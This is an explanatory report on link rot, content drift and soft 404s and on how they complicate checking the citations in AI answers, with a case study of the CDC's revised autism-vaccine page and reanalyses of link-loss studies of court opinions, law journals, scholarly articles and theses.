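# Link Rot, Content Drift and the Checking of AI-Generated Citations

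## What does checking a citation involve, and how can the source fail?

Link rot means that a web address stops leading to a usable page. Content drift means that the address still works, but the page's text has changed since someone cited it. Klein, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2014), in *Scholarly Context Not Found*, call the two problems together reference rot. Both are older than today's AI systems, but they now affect how people check those systems, because chatbots and research tools attach links to their answers and leave readers to open them.

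A link in an AI answer serves as a footnote. Scholars expect that others can and should check the sources they cite, as Klein and colleagues put it, and in the age of print that was always possible, even if it took visits to several libraries. The web made checking quicker but the sources less stable. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) define a citation in AI text as a web address, a bibliographic reference or an attributed snippet meant to support a claim, and they observe that users treat these citations as evidence. AI companies encourage this. OpenAI, for example, requires developers who display results from its web search tool to show the citations as prominent, clickable links.

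Human oversight of AI, where citations are concerned, means that people judge what a system has written and correct or reject it when it is wrong. A reader who already knows the subject can do some of that unaided. Everyone else depends on the source, and a full check of one citation comes down to five questions:

1. Did the source ever exist?
2. Can the reader open it now?
3. Is it the same text that the AI system cited?
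4. Does it support the claim?
5. Is it reliable?

Each question arises only if the answer to every earlier one is yes. Readers usually start with the second, by clicking the link, and consider the first only if the link fails. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated version of the check with three tests of increasing difficulty: whether the link works, whether the page covers the same topic as the claim, and whether it supports the claim's facts. These tests cover the second and fourth questions, but none separately checks whether the source ever existed, whether its text has changed or whether it deserves trust.

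### Where an AI system's links come from

A language model can write web addresses from what it retains of its training text, without opening a page. According to *Web search tool*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for its model Claude, Claude answers without searching when a request draws on stable knowledge such as established facts or mathematics. Any link in such an answer comes from memory. It may be exact, it may be an address that the page left years ago, or it may be a plausible address that never existed. The third question hardly applies to such a link, since the system read no text at the time of writing that anyone could compare with the page.

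When a model uses a search tool, it sends a query and receives the addresses, titles and text of matching pages. Claude's search citations include the address, the title and up to 150 characters of the source's text. Search tools rely on an index, a stored record of the web that can be out of date, and OpenAI lets developers turn off live access so that the model works only from cached or indexed results. A system can therefore cite a page that was already gone when it wrote the answer. In a study by Rao and colleagues, several systems cited pages that had once existed but no longer opened. The researchers suspect that these systems ran real searches over a partly outdated index.

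The model can also open a page and read it. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes a tool that retrieves the full text at an address for Claude and records the time of retrieval. The text may come from a stored copy, and Anthropic warns that it may not be the latest version. As a security measure, the tool accepts only addresses that the user supplied or that an earlier search or page returned, so Claude cannot use it to open an address it made up. Opening a page provides the strongest basis for a citation, because it ties the citation to a specific text and time. The reader of the finished answer usually cannot tell whether this happened, because a link from memory, a link from a search result and a link to a page that the system read all look the same on the screen.

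A deep research agent is an AI system that searches and reads the web in many steps, then writes a long report with citations. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of these systems, divides the work into planning, developing questions, exploring the web and generating the report. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes the process as a loop in which the agent plans smaller queries, retrieves and reads sources, and updates its picture of the subject until it can write with enough confidence. In Rao and colleagues' classification, an ordinary chatbot with search runs a single query.

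In that study, Google's agent averaged 113 links per query and OpenAI's averaged 41, compared with 3 to 24 for the chatbots. Searching the web does not guarantee that every link is real. Rao and colleagues suggest that an agent may combine patterns from the pages it has retrieved into a plausible address for a page that does not exist, though they could not confirm this without access to the systems' internal workings.

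### What a server reports and what an archive keeps

When a browser requests a page, the server (the computer that hosts the site) includes a three-digit status code in its reply, such as 200 for success. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (Zhang, 2026) sorts failures by what a checker can conclude from them. A page counts as dead if the server returns a 404 (nothing found at that address) or a 410 (permanently removed), or if the site name no longer exists. It counts as blocked if the server returns a 401, a 403 (request refused) or a 429 (too many requests). Any other error counts only as a failed attempt.

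Blocked pages are hard to classify because many sites block automated programs but let people in. For this reason, Rao and colleagues exclude 403 ("forbidden") responses from their count of broken links. Onweller and colleagues count them as broken, so the same citation can be broken in one study and not in the other.

A 200 can also be misleading, because it describes the server's reply and doesn't guarantee anything about what is on the page. Zhang found that pages returning a 200 included access-denied notices, puzzles that test whether the visitor is human, empty frames that a script had not yet filled, cookie notices in front of the article, and parked domains, which are expired or unused site names that show a placeholder or an advertisement. An error page or homepage that a server wrongly reports as a success is called a soft 404.

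To find soft 404s, Zhang requested a nonexistent address of sixteen random characters from each site. About 13% of the sites that answered returned a 200 status code, which signals success. An AI model then labelled 172 of these replies, 28 of them as genuine content, since a homepage or a list of articles reads like a normal page even at a nonsense address. A checker can recognise such a page as a failure only by knowing what the address should have led to.

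Web archives help with this by storing dated copies of web pages, called snapshots (or Mementos in some papers). The largest public collection is the Wayback Machine, which belongs to the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library. A snapshot shows what was at an address on a particular day, which the live page cannot do. Klein and colleagues require the snapshot to date from close to the time of citation, a condition earlier studies had overlooked, because a copy made three years later may not contain the text that was cited.

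### One sentence and its link

Suppose that in October 2025 an AI assistant wrote: "Vaccines do not cause autism, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention." The last words link to a page about autism and vaccines on the website of this agency, the main US public health body. The sentence is invented, but the page is real and supported the claim at the time. Scientific American reports that it cited decades of research showing that vaccines do not cause autism. A reader who clicked the link that month would have found the statement and correctly accepted the answer.

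Suppose instead that the assistant wrote the address from memory and got it wrong. The address begins with the agency's real site name but ends in a path that nobody at the agency ever created, so the reader sees a "page not found" screen. This is a fabricated citation, one to a source that never existed, and many papers call it hallucinated. The checker gets no further than the first question. The assistant's sentence is still true, and a good source for it was available, but the reader can't tell that from the link.

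Alternatively, the address was right, but the agency later took the page down. The reader sees the same screen in both cases. This link is a stale citation, meaning that the page once existed but can no longer be opened at its address, so the checker can't get past the second question. The reader ought to judge the assistant quite differently in the two cases, because in one it made up its evidence and in the other it cited a real page that somebody else removed. Rao and colleagues use the Wayback Machine to tell the cases apart. They call a dead link stale if the archive has any snapshot of its address and hallucinated if it has none. Archives miss many real pages, so a missing snapshot is evidence of fabrication but not proof.

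The agency might also have sent visitors from the old address to its homepage, with a status code of 200. The reader would then see a working official health site and might well conclude that the assistant had cited carelessly. Researchers disagree on how to classify such soft 404s. *SemLink* (2026), which presents a tool for testing links, groups them with parked domains and changed pages as semantic drift. For a person checking a claim, it makes more sense to treat a soft 404 as link rot, because the cited page is gone and the next step is to look for a snapshot.

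This page underwent content drift. On November 19, 2025, the agency replaced it with a new version, according to FactCheck.org's *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based* (2025). In the new text, the agency called the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim". It kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", with an asterisk and a footnote explaining that it did so because of an agreement with Senator Bill Cassidy.

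After that date, a hurried reader who follows the October link sees the heading and takes the assistant's sentence as confirmed, although the page now contradicts it. A careful reader reads further, wrongly decides that the assistant misreported the agency, and rejects an accurate answer. By July 2026, the agency had changed its statement again, and the new version still described the claim as not evidence-based, according to Funk (2026), in *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement*.

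The most important difference for checking is that a reader notices a dead link at once, while a drifted page opens normally and may give no sign that its text has changed. Klein and colleagues observe the same in ordinary browsing, where everyone has seen a 404 message but people rarely notice drift within a single session because it happens over a long time. The change to the vaccine page made national news, but most pages change without anyone reporting it.

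Many changes, such as a new menu or a corrected typing error, leave a citation as good as it was. Journal articles hardly change, especially in PDF form, while blogs, software pages and project sites change constantly. Zhang uses a stricter test, under which a citation has silently drifted if the source passage supported the claim at first and the live page still opens with usable content but no longer supports it. Applying that test requires a record of the original passage, which Zhang had from an earlier dataset but ordinary readers do not have.

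The fourth question is claim support, or whether the cited source, as the system saw it, supports the sentence. Suppose the assistant had linked its sentence to the agency's childhood vaccination schedule, and that the schedule contains nothing about autism. The page exists, opens, has not changed and is about vaccines, so someone would have to read it to discover that the claim is missing. Such failures are common. The leading commercial models that Onweller and colleagues tested gave working links at least 94% of the time and on-topic pages at least 80% of the time, but the pages supported only 39 to 77% of the claims.

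If a cited page loads but doesn't support the claim, the assistant may have misread it, or the page may have changed since the assistant read it. Nobody can tell which without the page's earlier text.

The last question is whether the source is reliable, and the same page shows why this needs a separate check. Suppose the assistant wrote in December 2025 that, according to the agency, the claim that vaccines do not cause autism is not evidence-based. The link works, the text is the same as when the assistant read it, and it supports the sentence. But FactCheck.org judged the revised page misleading. Susan Kressly, the president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, responded to it by citing more than 40 high-quality studies, covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries, that found no link between vaccines and autism. Even a perfect snapshot of the December page would contain the same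 errors. Readers have to consult other evidence to catch them, and have little reason to do so when they see a national health agency's name at the top of the page.

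## How many web sources cited by courts have disappeared or changed?

By June 2013, about half of the web addresses in US Supreme Court opinions no longer led to the material that the justices had cited. People found this by opening the pages and comparing them with the footnotes. Checking status codes alone would have found far fewer failures. Legal citations suit manual checking because a court usually states what its source shows, so someone who opens the link years later can generally tell whether the right material is still there.

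### Two counts of one court's links

*Something Rotten in the State of Legal Citation* (Liebler and Liebert, 2013) made the first detailed count. Liebler and Liebert searched the Lexis legal database for web addresses in Supreme Court opinions through the 2009–10 term. After removing false matches, they had 430 citations from 144 cases, the earliest from 1996. They found 29% of the links invalid. The justices cited more websites than Liebler and Liebert had expected, and links to government sites, which they had expected to last, were no more reliable than the rest.

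The two librarians explain their search at length but say little about how they tested the links, so their figure is hard to compare with the next one.

Jonathan Zittrain, Kendra Albert and Lawrence Lessig, all at Harvard Law School, published the second count in 2014. They use "reference rot" to mean that a link still works but no longer produces the cited information. This is narrower than Klein and colleagues' definition, but their headline figures also include dead links. On June 26, 2013, they took the Supreme Court's opinions from CourtListener, an online database, extracted 555 links and requested each one. Of these, 353 (63.6%) returned a status code of 200, which means success, 136 returned a 404, 56 got no answer from any server, 6 returned a 403 and 4 returned something else.

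Over the next two days, research assistants opened all 353 of the apparently working links and used the original footnotes to work out what the Court had meant to cite. They found the cited material at 277. That is 277 of 555, so almost exactly half had survived. (The published text has two slips here. It gives 49.9% as the share lost, when that is the share that survived, and it puts the correct pages at 76% of the 353, when the counts give 78.5% and 76 is the number of pages that failed.)

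The Harvard team gave three reasons why their figure was so much higher than Liebler and Liebert's 29%: they counted pages that opened with the wrong content, more time had passed, and they covered two more terms of the Court. Using status codes alone, they found a loss of 36%, and the extra time and newer cases could account for that difference of about 7 points. The other 14 points come from opening the pages to check their content.

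This split is valid only if the 29% counts only error pages, as the Harvard team believed. Kristina Niedringhaus, who reviewed the article for the online legal scholarship journal Jotwell, took the 29% to include links that opened but did not lead to the information in the opinion. If she is right, either the links decayed very quickly between the two counts or the two teams judged the same kind of page differently.

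### What a success code can hide

Of the 353 links that returned a success code, 76 had failed. An automatic link checker that relied only on those codes would have wrongly passed about one in five of these links.

Of those 76 pages, 32 redirected the visitor to another page and 29 showed a soft 404. Three were blank, seven had other faults, and the assistants labelled only five as updated. The redirects and soft 404s, which made up four-fifths of the hidden failures, were dead links. A better program could catch many of them, for example by noticing that an address for a specific document now leads to a homepage.

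The count of five updated pages out of 353 probably understates content drift. The assistants had the footnote but no copy of the original page, so they could notice a change only if it conflicted with the footnote. They could easily have missed a qualification that had been added or removed. Only one assistant judged each link, and the team did not report a second check to measure how often two people would agree.

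The one-in-five rate comes from links up to 17 years old, many of them to sites from the early web. The rate should be lower for links an AI system has just found, but the error will be in the same direction.

Error codes were more reliable. The Harvard team found that a 404, a server error or a failed connection almost always meant that the source was gone, except when a site was temporarily down.

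### Did Harvard's journals really lose more than 70% of their links?

The same researchers studied three Harvard law journals and found that more than 70% of the journals' links no longer produced the cited information, a figure that lawyers and journalists still repeat. In December 2013, ABA Journal's *'Link rot' is degrading legal research and case cites* reported that 70% of the links in the *Harvard Law Review* "don't work". That can't be right as worded, because about two-thirds of those links returned a success code. The 70% figure also looks too high.

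The problem lies in the sampling. In September 2012, the team collected 13,697 links from the three journals. These were far too many to open by hand, so the team drew a separate random sample for each status code, large enough to give a 5% margin of error within that code. This is a sensible way to learn how reliable each code is, but it makes rare codes a much larger share of the sample than of the journals' links. An overall survival rate must therefore weight each group by its real size, and the published percentages appear to be unweighted.

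The *Harvard Human Rights Journal* is the clearest example. Of all its links, 60% returned a success code, but the hand-checked sample seems to have contained 303 links with a success code, 253 with a 404, 109 with no server response and all 60 of the others, so only 42% of the sample had a success code. The assistants found the cited material at 195 of the 303, which is 27% of the whole sample of 725. The published survival rate is 29.9%, which would require only 22 more intact pages, and some of the journal's 21 links with a 403 may have opened in a browser. The published figure therefore looks like an unweighted share of the sample.

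A better estimate is the share of links that returned a 200 status code multiplied by the share of those that still showed the right material. The Harvard team did not publish this calculation, but it requires only their counts.

| Journal | Links returning 200 | Of those opened by hand, still correct | Estimated intact | Published as intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harvard Human Rights Journal* | 1,412 of 2,358 (59.9%) | 195 of 303 (64.4%) | 39% | 29.9% |
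| *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* | 3,855 of 5,911 (65.2%) | 228 of 348 (65.5%) | 43% | 34.2% |
| *Harvard Law Review* | 3,627 of 5,428 (66.8%) | 237 of 350 (67.7%) | 45% | 26.8% |

Across all three journals, an estimated 43% of links were intact and 57% were lost, give or take a few percentage points for sampling error. The estimate counts every link that returned a 403 error as lost. If all 276 of those links had opened correctly in a browser, the intact share would rise to 45%.

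The paper seems to swap the labels of the two larger journals in places. It lists 122 hand-checked pages that returned 403 errors for the *Journal of Law & Technology*, which had only 78 such links. Switching the labels back gives about 44% for each of the two journals and leaves the overall estimate at 43%.

The assistants also tended to mark a page as missing when they couldn't tell, which slightly inflates the measured loss. A fair summary is that the law reviews lost more than half of their links. That is still a bad result, but it is close to the Supreme Court's 50%, and the gap is much smaller than the published figures suggest.

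### Do older links fare worse?

Other evidence suggests that links are more likely to fail as they age, although Liebler and Liebert found no clear relationship between a link's age and whether it worked. The Harvard team saw more loss in older volumes of the journals. The best data come from the Chesapeake group, a set of law libraries that save copies of legal and policy documents published only online. The group checked the same 579 addresses every year, which avoids comparing old links with new links to quite different sites. Liebler and Liebert report that 8.3% of the addresses had failed in 2008, 14.3% in 2009, 27.6% in 2010, 30.4% in 2011 and 37.7% in 2012. By the 2013 report, the figure was 44%.

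Librarians chose those documents for their lasting value to lawyers, so the sample doesn't represent everything that courts cite. It did include many official sources, but according to ABA Journal, more than half of the group's links to .gov addresses had stopped working within five years. The same article credits the group with the claim that an average web page lasts between 44 and 75 days. That figure can't describe these documents, since more than 90% of their addresses still worked in the first annual check.

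Nobody appears to have repeated the Harvard hand check of the US Supreme Court's links since 2014. The closest study, *Available At?* (Probst, 2020), covers a smaller court system. Probst searched opinions of the Arkansas Supreme Court and Court of Appeals from May 2002 to December 2019 for every web link he could find, and found 117 in 92 opinions. When he opened each one in a browser, 74 (63%) no longer led directly to what the court had intended.

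That is higher than the Supreme Court's figure, but the two are only loosely comparable. Many of the lost links pointed to the Arkansas courts' own website, which had moved. A few addresses in Probst's list lack the colon after "https", so typing errors rather than link rot might have broken them. But Probst also counted some links as good even though they led only to an organisation's front page, where a reader would have to search for the relevant rule.

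Nate Russell, a lawyer at the legal information nonprofit Courthouse Libraries BC, ran an automatic check on all 206 links that the Supreme Court of Canada had cited from 1998 to 2016. His article *The Sweet Morbidity of Link Rot*, published in Slaw in early 2017, reports that of 29 links from 2016, 21 returned a success code, seven redirected and one was dead. Of 17 links from 2011, only three returned a success code, while ten redirected and four were dead. Russell regarded redirects as links likely to fail soon. But some may have led to the right page at its new address, and the check did not examine content, so the number of 2011 links lost could be anywhere from four to fourteen or more.

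These later counts make it unlikely that the early studies found only a temporary problem of the early web. They can't show whether a typical court link lasts longer now than it did in 2013. Someone would have to open the links again to find out.

### Why legal sources decay

Most of the causes are mundane, such as organisations redesigning their websites with no reason to think about footnotes in other people's documents. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia kept its documents on the United Nations website, where many articles in the *Harvard Human Rights Journal* cited them. In 2001 the tribunal moved to its own site, and the old address of every document then redirected to the new homepage. A reader who wants a particular indictment has to search for it from there. This move may help explain why 22% of that journal's apparently working links were redirects, compared with 14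 or 15% in the other two journals.

A change of management can have the same effect. The White House website passes to each new administration, and after one overhaul, the addresses of press releases from the early 2000s all led to the press office's front page. The Arkansas courts abandoned their old web address, which their opinions had used to direct lawyers to new forms, filing instructions and proposed rules. None of those links now works.

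Even the Supreme Court broke links in its own opinions. It posted video evidence from two cases on its website and cited the addresses, then moved the videos without redirecting the old addresses.

Sometimes an owner lets a domain name lapse and a stranger buys it. In 2011, Justice Samuel Alito cited a page at ssnat.com in an opinion about violent video games. The original content disappeared, and someone took over the address and posted a message that begins "Aren't you glad you didn't cite to this webpage" and names Alito's footnote. The link still opens. This new owner revealed the change, but a less scrupulous one could have posted text that appeared to support or contradict the opinion.

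Undated updates are harder to spot. In a 2009 case about broadcasting rules, Justice Stephen Breyer cited a station count from the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which funds public radio and television stations. The corporation kept updating the count on its page without dating the changes, so the page stopped matching the opinion, and a reader cannot tell from the page alone whether Breyer misread it. Links to databases are worse because the results may differ with each click. Critics have also accused the White House of rewriting old press releases without marking the changes.

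Officials also sometimes remove pages on purpose. On January 31, 2025, the US Department of Health and Human Services and its agencies took down webpages that doctors and researchers relied on, with no notice or explanation. According to Public Citizen, the advocacy group whose lawyers brought the resulting lawsuit, a federal court later ordered the government to restore hundreds of pages. The dispute did not concern citations in court opinions, but it shows that a .gov address does not guarantee that a page will stay online.

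### What readers lose when a court's source disappears

When a web source cited by a court disappears or changes, often very little is lost. Courts link to dictionaries, background reading and websites that feature in the facts of a case. One Arkansas judge quoted a Bob Dylan song in a dissent and linked to the announcement of Dylan's Nobel Prize. That link is now dead, but its loss doesn't affect the law. Links are also a small part of what judges cite. ABA Journal reports that they made up less than 2% of citations in the Texas courts on average.

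Broken links cause trouble when a court's reasoning depends on the source, because American courts generally follow earlier decisions, and later judges and lawyers need to know what those decisions rested on. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether a judge violated a defendant's right to due process by using a computerised risk assessment at sentencing. The opinion linked to the tool's manual, but Probst found the link broken. In another of his examples, the Arkansas Supreme Court explained a new rule on lawyer–client privilege by citing a draft report that no longer opens at its address.

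*Scott v. Harris*, a 2007 Supreme Court case about a police car chase, depended on a video. The majority and Justice John Paul Stevens disagreed about what it showed, and the majority invited readers to judge for themselves, writing "We are happy to allow the videotape to speak for itself." When Liebler and Liebert tried the web address in the opinion, it no longer worked, although the video was still elsewhere on the Court's site. Readers who didn't find it there could only compare the two descriptions of it.

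Supreme Court justices also look up facts for themselves. Liebler and Liebert cite the legal scholar Allison Orr Larsen, who examined more than a hundred of the Court's most important cases from 2000 to 2010 and found that 56% mentioned facts from outside the record, which neither side had put before the Court. Larsen counted 72 website citations for such statistics. The opposing lawyers had no chance to challenge those numbers before the decision, so the link is the main way to check them afterwards. The Court now saves cited online material as PDFs and lists it by case in *Online Sources Cited in Opinions*, but most courts' older links have no such backup.

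A reader of another Jotwell review of Liebler and Liebert's article objected that none of this is new, since judges have always cited books that go out of print, and few people today could say what Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes meant in 1905 when he mentioned "Mr. Herbert Spencer's Social Statics". The reviewer replied that libraries and book-scanning projects still hold nearly everything the Supreme Court ever cited on paper, and can usually send it to a reader's computer. The reply is persuasive about access. An obscure book may take a week to arrive, but many libraries own the same edition, and its publisher can't change the words in every copy.

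## How many web sources cited in scholarly articles have disappeared or changed?

Most of the web pages that scientists cite still open a few years later, but only about a quarter of those that open have exactly the same text as when the citing article came out. Many of the changes don't hinder someone checking a citation. The number that do is much less certain, because the largest studies measured changes in text, not whether the page still supports the article.

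Scholars also cite the web differently from judges. An article may link to a software homepage simply to credit the software. Scholarly articles contain far too many links for anyone to open by hand, so researchers have mostly relied on programs, which can detect that two texts differ but can't easily determine whether the difference matters.

### One article in five

Klein and colleagues collected articles published between 1997 and 2012 from arXiv, where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers, from the publisher Elsevier, and from PubMed Central, an archive of mostly biomedical research. After filtering, they had 1.84 million articles, of which 392,939 contained a total of 1,059,742 references to ordinary web pages, such as project sites and blogs. They left out links to other journal articles, assuming that persistent identifiers such as DOIs keep those working.

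In *Reference rot in web-based scholarly communication and link decoration*, Klein and Van de Sompel (2015) report the results of a program that requested every linked address and retried the failures two weeks later. For articles published in 2012, 13% of the links in arXiv papers, 22% in Elsevier papers and 14% in PubMed Central papers were dead within two years of publication. For articles from 2005, the figures were 18%, 41% and 36%. The true losses were probably higher, because the program counted a link as working if it returned any success code, and about a fifth of those codes were misleading in the Supreme Court study.

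The team also searched six web archives for a snapshot of each page taken within 14 days before or after the article's publication. About 75% of the references had no such snapshot.

Klein and Van de Sompel concede that they chose the 14 days "somewhat arbitrarily", and the rule can reject snapshots that match what the author saw and accept ones that don't. If a page has not changed for ten years, a snapshot from any of those years shows what the author saw, but the rule rejects all except those taken near publication. A news site's front page can change many times in two weeks, but the rule would still accept a snapshot of it. The rule also uses the publication date in place of the day the author looked at the page, which may have been months earlier.

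The team then classed an article as "immune" if it cited no ordinary web pages, "healthy" if every page it cited still opened and had a timely snapshot, and "infected" if any cited page failed either test. They estimated the rate for all of science, technology and medicine by scaling up from the Elsevier articles, which they had sampled at random and whose numbers grew at about the same pace as the whole literature. By this estimate, about one in five of all articles published in 2012, and seven in ten of those that cited ordinary web pages, were infected.

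These figures reflect gaps in the archives more than lost pages. Of the 4,981 infected arXiv papers from 2004, only 2,281 had a dead link. In the other 2,700, every link still worked, and the papers counted as infected only because at least one linked page had no timely archived copy. Some of those pages may not have changed. Dead links were much more common among infected Elsevier articles from the same year, and only 535 of those 3,326 articles had none.

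An infected article is therefore one with at least one web source that a reader either can't open or can't compare with a copy from the time. This is an obstacle to checking, but it does not mean that a fifth of sources have disappeared. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* (Macgregor and Davidson, 2025), for example, misquotes the result as a fifth of links, when it is a fifth of articles.

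### Comparing old snapshots with live pages

Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2016), in *Scholarly Context Adrift*, used the same million references to find out how many of the pages had changed. They replaced the 14-day rule with a comparison of archived snapshots. For each reference, they searched 19 archives for the last snapshot before the article's publication and the first one after it. If the two were identical, the page had probably stayed the same in between, so either snapshot could represent what the author cited, even if they were taken a year apart.

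They treated two snapshots as identical only if the pair scored a perfect 100 on each of four similarity measures. To show how the measures behave, they compared "birds eat cats" with "cats eat birds" and with "birds eat cake".

| Measure | What it compares | Score for "cats eat birds" | Score for "birds eat cake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simhash | A 64-digit fingerprint computed from short fragments of each text | 67.2 | 73.4 |
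| Jaccard | The set of different characters in each text | 100 | 90.9 |
| Sørensen–Dice | The same sets, with more weight on what they share | 100 | 95.2 |
| Cosine | The words in each text, with more weight on distinctive ones | 100 | 50.3 |
| Average of the four | | 91.8 | 77.5 |

The Simhash score is the share of positions at which the two fingerprints match, which is 43 of 64 for the reordered sentence and 47 of 64 for the one about cake.

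Jaccard divides the number of distinct characters found in both texts by the number found in either. The text "birds eat cats" has ten distinct characters, counting the space, and "birds eat cake" has the same ten plus a "k", so the score is 10/11, or 90.9%. Sørensen–Dice doubles the number of shared characters and divides it by the sum of the two texts' distinct character counts, which gives 20/21, or 95.2%. Neither measure accounts for character order or frequency.

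Cosine similarity works on whole words. The published score of 50.3 fits a standard weighting that counts the shared words "birds" and "eat" as 1 each, and "cats" and "cake", which each appear in only one sentence, as about 1.4. The score is then 2 / (2 + 1.4²), or roughly one half.

The four measures together make a strict test of whether two texts are the same, because simhash detects changes of order that the other three miss and cosine is very sensitive to new words. Jones and colleagues tried the test on 120,734 pairs of snapshots that the original servers had marked as unchanged, and 98.9% of the pairs scored 100 on all four measures. That trial compared archived copies only with each other, not with live pages. Archives add their own text to the pages they store, and the program had to strip it out, so a few of the differences it later found between archived and live pages may be false.

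The scores are much less useful for judging how far a page has changed. Almost any two long pages in English use the whole alphabet, so Jaccard and Sørensen–Dice scores will be high even if the pages are unrelated. Simhash fingerprints of unrelated texts match at about half their positions by chance, and Jones and colleagues note that this score rarely falls below 40. An average of 80 therefore doesn't mean four-fifths of the text is the same.

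More seriously for anyone checking a claim, changing "birds eat cats" to "cats eat birds" reverses the meaning but still gets an average score of 91.8, well above the score for replacing "cats" with "cake".

### From a million references to 57,026

In August 2015, the program compared each trustworthy snapshot with the live page at the same address. At every step, some references dropped out.

| Step | References left |
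|---|---|
| All references to ordinary web pages | 1,059,742 |
| With a snapshot from before publication and one from after | 680,136 |
| With text in both snapshots that the program could compare | 648,253 |
| With identical text in both snapshots | 313,591 |
| With a live page that the program could compare | 241,091 |
| With a live page identical to the snapshot | 57,026 |

The study's best-known result comes from the last two rows. Of the 241,091 live pages, only 57,026 (23.65%) had the same text as when the article citing them came out, so about three out of four had changed.

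That fraction leaves out the dead links. Of the 313,591 references with a trustworthy snapshot, 67,071 (21%) no longer led to any live content, 184,065 (59%) led to changed text, and 5,429 (2%) led to a different type of file or to one the program couldn't process. Only 57,026 (about 18%) were both live and unchanged. The 18% figure is more useful to a reader who doesn't yet know whether a link works.

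Dividing the 57,026 by the full million, which gives 5%, would be a mistake. For most of the other references, nobody knows whether the text changed, because there is no pair of matching snapshots to compare it with.

Jones and colleagues also overstate one result. They count 190,150 references with neither a live page nor a trustworthy snapshot, and conclude that any trace of these has vanished. But only 151,888 references in the whole collection had no snapshot at all, so at least 38,000 of the 190,150 had some archived copy. Nobody could prove that these copies matched what the author saw, but a reader might still find the cited fact in them.

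### What does "three out of four changed" mean for a checker?

Any difference in the text counted as a change, even a new menu item or a new year in the copyright line, so the figure overstates the harm to someone checking a claim.

The kind of page cited also matters. About a third of the references (340,498) pointed to the front page of a website. The most common address was the homepage of R, a free statistics program, with 6,697 references. Authors normally cite that page to identify the software they used, which it does equally well after the R project posts news of another release. Jones and colleagues accept that change may matter less for a project's website than for a specific document. They point out that settling the question would require asking authors what they meant to cite and readers whether the current page is good enough.

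In another respect, the figure may be too low. The method kept only pages whose text was the same in snapshots from just before and just after publication, so it discarded 334,662 references to pages that had already changed. For example, a paper cited the homepage of the IceCube Neutrino Observatory, a physics experiment, in August 2009, and the page's text and design changed completely between the snapshots of May and late August that year. The method therefore excluded this page from the comparison with the live web, but included a table of astronomical data at the University of Hawaii that had not changed in 19 years.

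The filter doesn't remove every changeable page. If an archive copied a page a few days before publication and again a few days after, the two copies could easily match even if the owner rewrote the page every month. Still, probably more than 76% of the live pages in the full collection had changed in some way.

The average scores give only a rough idea of how much the pages changed. For articles published in 2012, about 25% of the cited pages were unchanged in August 2015. About 60% were either unchanged or scored above 80 for Elsevier and PubMed Central, and about 70% for arXiv. So for more than a third of the references, the page had changed but remained fairly similar, and the remaining 30 to 40% had either changed more or gone dead. For articles from 2009, the share above 80 was about 60% for arXiv and 40% for the other two collections. Larger changes and dead links both accumulate over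 time, but even a page that scored above 80 could have a rewritten conclusion rather than just a new menu.

In the Supreme Court study, 78% of the pages that returned a success code still showed the cited material, whereas only 24% of the live pages in the scholarly study had identical text. Most of this gap comes from the different tests, since a page can change its wording and still contain the cited material. Jones and colleagues compare the 76% of live pages that had changed in their study with "around 50%" for content drift at the Supreme Court, but that 50% is the share of all links that had failed, including dead ones.

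To measure how often cited pages stop supporting the claims they were cited for, a researcher needs the old and new versions of each page, the exact claim, and a judgement on whether each version supports it. Jones and colleagues had both versions of each page but did not look at the claims, while the Supreme Court team had the claims but no old versions.

Zhang measured drift in a different set of sources, the web pages cited in ExpertQA, a dataset of claims that experts had checked against those pages. Zhang selected 6,156 pairs of a claim and a cited page where the experts had found that the page fully or partly supported the claim. Zhang then fetched the pages again in October 2026 and had an AI model judge whether they still supported the claims. By this measure, 5.8% of the citations had silently drifted.

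The result depends heavily on excluding pages that only appear to have loaded. When Zhang treated every page with a success code as the source, the apparent drift rate rose to 21.9%, because an access-denied notice or an empty frame doesn't support any claim. Among the cited pages, four hosts, including the journal publishers MDPI, BioMed Central and Springer, accounted for two-thirds of the notices and bot checks that returned a success code.

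The 5.8% can't simply replace the 76%, because ExpertQA's sources are not a sample of what journal articles cite, and about a quarter of the cited addresses blocked Zhang's simpler program. But the gap is so large that far fewer pages probably lose the cited support than have some change in their text.

### What people found when they opened the links in theses

In *Reference Rot in the Repository*, Massicotte and Botter (2017) examined 664 doctoral theses submitted at Concordia University in Montreal from 2011 to 2015. Of the 11,437 web links in the theses, 23% were dead when a program tested them in late 2015 and early 2016. The rate was 31% for theses from 2011 and already 15% for those from 2015. Students work on a thesis for years, so some links may have been old, or even broken, when the thesis was submitted.

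The two librarians then opened 990 live links from 49 of the theses by hand. They compared 764 of the pages with snapshots from the Wayback Machine. The rest had no snapshot, so the librarians relied on clues such as dates on the page and the student's description of the source. They found changes at 492 links, about half, and sorted the changes by type.

| What they found | Links | Share of the 990 live links |
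|---|---|---|
| No change | 498 | 50% |
| Minor change, such as a new design or menu | 179 | 18% |
| Site that updates continually, such as Wikipedia or a news site | 34 | 3% |
| Major change, but content still findable | 42 | 4% |
| Content lost, for example because someone had sold the site name | 54 | 5% |
| Error page with a success code | 35 | 4% |
| Other, including missing images, broken scripts and faulty snapshots | 148 | 15% |

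The lost pages and the error pages are link rot that the program missed. Together they make up 89 of the 990 links, or 9%. That is less than half the rate of hidden failures among the Supreme Court's links, as one might expect, since these citations are newer.

Of the 901 links that led to a real page, 403 (45%) showed some change. More than half of those changes were minor or came from sites that update all the time. Only 42 pages, about 5% of the 901, had changed in a major way. Counting every case in the "other" group as a major change would raise the figure to 21%, but that group includes pages with problems caused by the browser or the archive.

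People who looked at the pages found less change than Jones and colleagues did with a program, and most of the changes they could classify were harmless. The pages also had less time to change, since the oldest theses were about five years old. Massicotte and Botter write that 11% of live links had permanently lost their content, but the 54 lost pages are 11% of the changed links and about 5% of the live ones.

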